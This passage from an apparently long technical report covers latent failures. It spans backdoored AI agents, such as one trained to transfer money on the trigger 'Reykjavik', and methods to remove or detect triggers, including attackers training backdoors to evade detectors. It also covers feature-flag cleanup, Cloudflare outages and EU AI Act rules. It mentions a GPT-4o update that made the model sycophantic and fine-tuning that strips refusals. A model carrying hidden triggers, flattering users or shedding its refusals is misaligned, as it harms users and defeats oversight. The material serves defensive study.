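Fu and Gao's edit could also work when the trigger was unknown. They added polite endings such as "thank you" to ordinary prompts in place of the real trigger, then removed the main direction in which the adapter responded. Attack success fell to zero because these adapters had one dominant direction that almost any added ending would activate. Their theory predicts that the method fails when a backdoor is spread evenly over several directions, and one of their test models fitted that prediction.

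Planting a second backdoor also carries a risk. In 115 experiments with agents, Huang and colleagues found that this step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% survived intact and 10% in part. In the remaining 19%, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action, so an agent that used to transfer money on seeing "Reykjavik" might delete a file instead. A defender should therefore choose a harmless action for the second backdoor.

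Training the second backdoor away then removed most of what was left of the original, whose success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 cases. Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors together. Adding another backdoor then erased only about 36% of them. In one agent that no longer misbehaved, the researchers examined which words its internal states favored when the original trigger was present. Traces of the old backdoor remained in the middle layers, although the agent did its normal task.

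## Finding and removing latent behavior before a change exposes it

Engineers usually look for unwanted behavior by testing, but a clean result shows only that the behavior is rare on inputs like the ones they tried. Suppose a behavior appears on a share p of a system's inputs, and testers try n inputs, each chosen independently from the same mix. The chance that they miss it every time is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

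If p is 0.1% and the testers try 1,000 inputs, they have a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### What a clean test result rules out

Testers can turn this around and ask how common the behavior could be after a clean result. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the behavior's rate is about 0.03%. If the system then handles 10 million requests, the behavior could still appear in about 3,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one case in 10 million requests would take about 30 million clean tests.

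The bound holds only if the tests are a fair sample of what the system will receive. If none of the test prompts can contain a backdoor's trigger, the testers will see no failures however many prompts they try, and they will learn nothing about how often the trigger will occur after release. Even with a fair sample, the failures may not be evenly spread. An average rate of 0.03% could mean that one small customer, whose network address happens to be the trigger, gets the bad behavior every time.

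The bound also applies only to the system tested. No number of tests on Egashira and colleagues' unpruned models would have predicted how they behaved after pruning. Testers can test several versions, but dividing 10,000 tests among 20 versions leaves 500 for each, which raises the bound for each to 0.6%.

Finally, evaluators have to recognize the behavior as a failure. None of the tests OpenAI required before launching its April 2025 update measured sycophancy, so a flattering answer could not count against the model.

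### Deleting old flags and dead code

Deleting latent code prevents it from running again, without anyone having to guess what would trigger it. But programmers add flags faster than they delete them. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) traced the flags in two large open-source projects up to August 2025: Kubernetes, which manages programs that run across many servers, and GitLab, a platform for developing software.

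| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period with flags | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags still present | 155 | 403 |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |

Programmers added 35% more flags than they removed in Kubernetes and 13% more in GitLab. The Kubernetes percentage may be too low. On three occasions, programmers reformatted or re-sorted about 200 existing entries, and the automatic count seems to have recorded each as a removal and a new addition. Excluding these would raise the surplus to about 65% without changing the number of flags left over. Kubernetes programmers also write a planned removal version next to some flags, which makes overdue ones easy to spot.

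Deleting flags takes time. The delivery company DoorDash has over 56,000, and by May 2026 it counted 1,659 as stale, roughly meaning that nobody had changed them for 90 days but the code still referred to them. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) estimates that removing one by hand takes one to two hours, so clearing the backlog would take about 1,700 to 3,300 hours. DoorDash's programmers also create about 2,300 new flags a month.

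Chandratre and Datar built a system of AI agents that finds the code belonging to a flag, deletes it, runs the tests and submits the result for review. Of 50 removals, engineers accepted 31 unchanged and 14 after minor revisions. In the other five, the system had missed one or two function calls in a long chain, and an engineer had to finish the removal. The average removal cost $4.79 and took 13.8 minutes. At that price, clearing the backlog would cost about $8,000, not counting engineers' review time.

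Chandratre and Datar noticed no bugs from the 50 removals. By the formula above, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, or nearly 100 faulty removals in the whole backlog.

Age alone is a poor guide to which flags to remove. According to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), Google treats an experiment's flag as stale if its value has not changed for a long time. That works for experiments, but it would be a mistake to delete an emergency control, such as the red button in Google's quota check, which may also go unchanged for years. DoorDash keeps a list of flags that its search for stale flags should skip.

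Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes SCARF, a tool that maps which parts of the code use which others, adds records of what has actually run, and proposes deleting whatever nothing can reach. In five years, it removed more than 100 million lines through over 370,000 changes. An earlier version examined one piece of code at a time, so two dead functions that called each other both appeared to be in use. Analyzing the whole codebase together increased the amount of dead code removed from one of Meta's largest codebases by nearly 50%.

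Deleting dead code is part of a larger maintenance effort. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) reports that over 14% of code changes are explicitly devoted to improving existing code. Neither Meta nor DoorDash reports how many incidents its deletions prevented, so the main evidence for deleting dead code still comes from accidents like Knight Capital's.

### Deletions that cause failures

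A careless deletion can itself bring back retired behavior. Suppose the shop from the beginning had written its delivery charge like this:

```
if flag("use_new_rate", default=False):
    charge = new_rate(parcel)
else:
    charge = old_rate(parcel)
```

The live servers set the flag to true, so every customer pays the new rate. The default in the code is false, so a cleanup tool that reads only the code treats the flag as always false and deletes `new_rate`. Customers then pay the old charge again. To prevent this, DoorDash's agents look up the flag's live value, and an engineer confirms it before the agents delete anything.

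Meta acknowledges that some of SCARF's wrong deletions have reached users. These tend to involve functions that a program calls indirectly, for example by assembling the function's name from pieces of text as it runs. Records of past use help, but a function that runs only at the end of the tax year can go unused for months and appear dead. SCARF therefore also searches for the name as plain text and keeps the code if it finds a match. This leaves some dead code in place, which Meta considers the lesser problem. Meta does not publish the number of wrong deletions.

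Cloudflare ran into trouble with two cleanups in early 2026. One of its routers in Miami had a rule for announcing routes, which tell other networks what traffic to send there. Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, show the real configuration, which worked roughly like this:

```
if route.is_internal and route in bogota_list:
    announce(route)
```

Cloudflare no longer needed to send traffic for its data center in Bogotá through Miami, so engineers used an automated system to delete the Bogotá list. The rule stayed behind with one condition fewer:

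```
if route.is_internal:
    announce(route)
```

Removing the list from Cloudflare's routing rule made the rule match every internal route for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. For 25 minutes, other companies' traffic flowed into Miami, where firewalls discarded up to about 12 gigabits a second. The list looked like a leftover, but it had limited which routes the rule matched, much like the workaround that Anthropic's engineers removed in 2025 had kept another behavior in check. Deleting the whole rule would have been safe. Cloudflare said it would add an automatic check for rules with empty or faulty conditions.

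The next cleanup concerned blocks of internet addresses that customers own and Cloudflare announces for them. A new task was supposed to find the blocks that customers wanted to remove and delete them. It requested the list with an option called `pending_delete` but gave the option no value. As Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain, the server ignored the empty option and returned every block, and the task started deleting them all. In 50 minutes, about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks went offline. (The post puts the whole incident at 6 hours 7 minutes, but its own timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03, gives an hour less.)

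Cloudflare had tested what happens when a customer removes a block, but not when the task acts by itself. The task was part of a program to make changes safer by automating risky manual steps.

### Staged settings, checks and limits

Cloudflare completed that program in spring 2026. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes a tool called Snapstone, which sends a new setting or data file to a small part of the network first, watches for errors and automatically undoes the change if they rise. Most configuration changes no longer reach every server at once. Cloudflare believes that the oversized file of November 2025 would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible because that file caused errors soon after servers loaded it, but the company has not published a comparison of outages before and after the program. The February incident offers some indirect support for staging,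 because the faulty task worked through the blocks gradually and about three quarters of them were still online when an engineer stopped it.

Staging works only if each stage lasts long enough for the trigger to occur. A half-hour stage would have missed Claude Code's caching bug, for example. Even half an hour is too long for updates to a bot-detection file that changes every five minutes.

Checking data before use is a better safeguard when the data must move quickly, and PCheck's results show that such checks can catch most bad settings. But a program also needs a safe response when a check fails. In November, Cloudflare's new proxy detected that the file was too long and then crashed. Cloudflare's servers are now supposed to keep the last settings that worked. If they have none, they let traffic through or block it, depending on which is less harmful for that service.

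A stricter type system can catch some mistakes before a program runs. Tuber and Trumic partly blame the February outage on the server's treatment of `pending_delete` as text, which can be empty. If the server had accepted only "true" or "false", it could have rejected the request. Strict types do not determine what a program does after an error, so Cloudflare has also banned `unwrap`, the command behind the November crash, outside tests and build scripts. An AI reviewer checks all code for violations of this and similar rules, and anything it flags needs an extra human review. Moving old code to a stricter language takes much longer, as the December outage in Cloudflare's old proxy showed.

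A rate limit can stop a runaway program when other safeguards fail, but Knight Capital's order router had none. After the February outage, Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker that would halt changes when they happen too fast or affect too much at once. The faulty task in that outage took about 22 address blocks offline per minute. A limit of 50 per hour without human approval would have stopped it in less than three minutes. Such a limit would also interrupt some large but legitimate changes, so someone has to choose the number and handle the exceptions.

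Limits and emergency controls can contain latent faults because they rarely run. The cap of 200 features that brought down Cloudflare's proxy was a safety limit. Teams can find such faults by deliberately using these controls. On April 7, 2026, for example, more than 200 Cloudflare employees practiced getting into essential systems through the backup routes they would need if an outage blocked the normal ones.

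### Testing the model that will actually run

Developers cannot delete a behavior from a finished model as cleanly as they can delete a function from a program. Further training may only suppress the behavior, and filtering the training data helps only before the model learns from it, so developers depend more on testing.

Zhan and colleagues call for models to be evaluated in the form in which they will be deployed. A hospital that fine-tunes a model, compresses its weights to 4 bits each and adds a system prompt should therefore run its safety tests after all three steps. It should also run them on the finished product, because faults can lie outside the model, as they did in Claude Code.

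If a full set of tests takes a day, retesting all 64 combinations of two versions of each layer would take about two months. An operator can avoid most of this work by testing only the combination it uses and repeating the tests when any layer changes. A publisher of open weights doesn't have this option because it can't know what users will do with them. It can compress and fine-tune a few copies in common ways and test those, but a clean result covers only the versions it tested.

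Retesting can detect smaller changes if engineers compare the two versions prompt by prompt. Suppose the old version passes 800 of 1,000 prompts and the new one passes 780. Judged by the totals alone, a drop of 20 is unremarkable, because chance would typically move the difference by about 18. But suppose the new version failed 40 prompts that the old one passed, and passed 20 that the old one failed. Chance would typically move the difference between those two counts by only about 8 (the square root of 60), so the same drop is now two and a half times as large as chance would typically produce. Engineers still have to repeat those 40 prompts, as Cacioli did, to find out which losses are real.

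### Searching for a trigger that nobody knows

Tests can miss a hidden behavior even when they are run on the right version, because they may never contain its trigger. Two methods from 2026 instead search for traces of hidden behavior inside the model.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a reference that has learned only the suspect's ordinary behavior. To create the reference, they take a public model that they trust and train it on about 10,000 everyday prompts until its internal states closely match the suspect's. The trigger is very unlikely to be among these prompts, so the reference has no chance to learn the hidden behavior. They then measure the mismatch on new prompts:

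score(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h is a model's internal state at the end of prompt x, and the sum runs over the layers. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the states.

The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. A language model wrote the prompts without information about the backdoors, although the researchers had asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. One suspect quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On the second score, prompts with this trigger were 204 standard deviations above normal. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter were 6 above, and prompts that showed an obsession with a fictional series were 2.7 above, although neither kind set off the backdoor. An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger could use these smaller increases to work toward it.

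Trigger prompts stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations in all eight backdoored models. The method did much worse at finding political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where the figure was 0.85 or 1.76 standard deviations, depending on which score was used.

False alarms are hard to assess because the method ranks groups without determining whether any of them indicates a real problem. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the top 5% of groups, about 26 here, as notable, but every model has a top 5%, even a clean one. The auditor has to judge whether the highest-ranked groups share a theme. In a follow-up test outside the paper, the top four groups for a clean model had no clear theme, and three of them scored much lower when the researchers repeated the matching with different prompts. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model.

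The researchers also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to escape detection. This made it much less reliable, working at most 48% of the time, but they tried this with only one backdoor. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, there are no near misses to find, and if the trusted model has the same hidden behavior as the suspect, comparing them may not reveal it.

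Khilar searches for the trigger without running the suspect model at all, which is safer if the model might do something harmful. The method starts from ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made to a block of weights, and measures how strongly this change acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

s(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

where x_k is the token's representation at that point in the original model. These values are of little use by themselves, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever it teaches. Two unrelated clean models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its values in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

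z(k) = (s(k) − clean average for k) / (clean standard deviation for k)

The method reports the word with the highest z in any of the early layers it examines. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of the whole vocabulary. Khilar counts 14 ordinary backdoored models from two families, and the method found part of the trigger in all of them.

The same numbers can serve as a simple test for backdoors. At first, the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the clean models used for comparison. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that experiment. But with only six clean models, the testing formula allows a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%. Even a 5% rate would be a problem for a public hub. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, checking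 1,000 models would produce about 50 false alarms for each real find.

Khilar's main results come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that scored perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Finding the trigger does not remove the backdoor, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar reset all the examined weights to their original values. But an auditor who has found part of a trigger can confirm it with a few prompts and then train the model to ignore it.

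Both methods are designed for behavior that a trigger in the input activates. Nobody has shown that they would find behavior that appears only after someone compresses or fine-tunes the model.

### What rules require after a change

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

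The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain who is responsible for a model after someone modifies it. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original provider, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model. OpenAI would therefore remain responsible for the same model after an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

Under the guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. According to Freshfields, a company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure should use a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and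 a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A company that becomes a provider this way has obligations only for its modification.

The European Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). None of the fine-tuning experiments in the earlier sections would have come close. Even the long attempt by O'Brien and colleagues to restore knowledge of biological threats used about 0.06% as much text as the original training, or one six-hundredth of the threshold. Guo and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with 25 weight updates, and quantization can require no training.

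Computing power is therefore a poor measure of what a modification might expose. The threshold is meant to determine who takes on a provider's duties, and a very low one would impose them on thousands of small companies that fine-tune a model for their own use. But it also allows a company to weaken a model's refusals without becoming responsible for the model under these rules.

The Act's separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring, will require providers to have a system reassessed if they substantially modify it. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the EU has postponed these rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover.

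Developers can set stricter rules for themselves. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Such changes use no training compute, so they would never reach the EU's threshold. But Anthropic made the promise after complaints about the quality of Claude's programming, and it did not specify which safety tests, if any, the set includes.

A rule for prompt changes also works only if someone recognizes a change as a prompt change, which may not have happened at xAI. A more reliable rule would require developers to compare the full prompt, settings and weights before and after each release, and to run new tests whenever any of them differs. Even this would probably have missed Claude Code's caching bug, which changed what the model received only after a user had been away for an hour.
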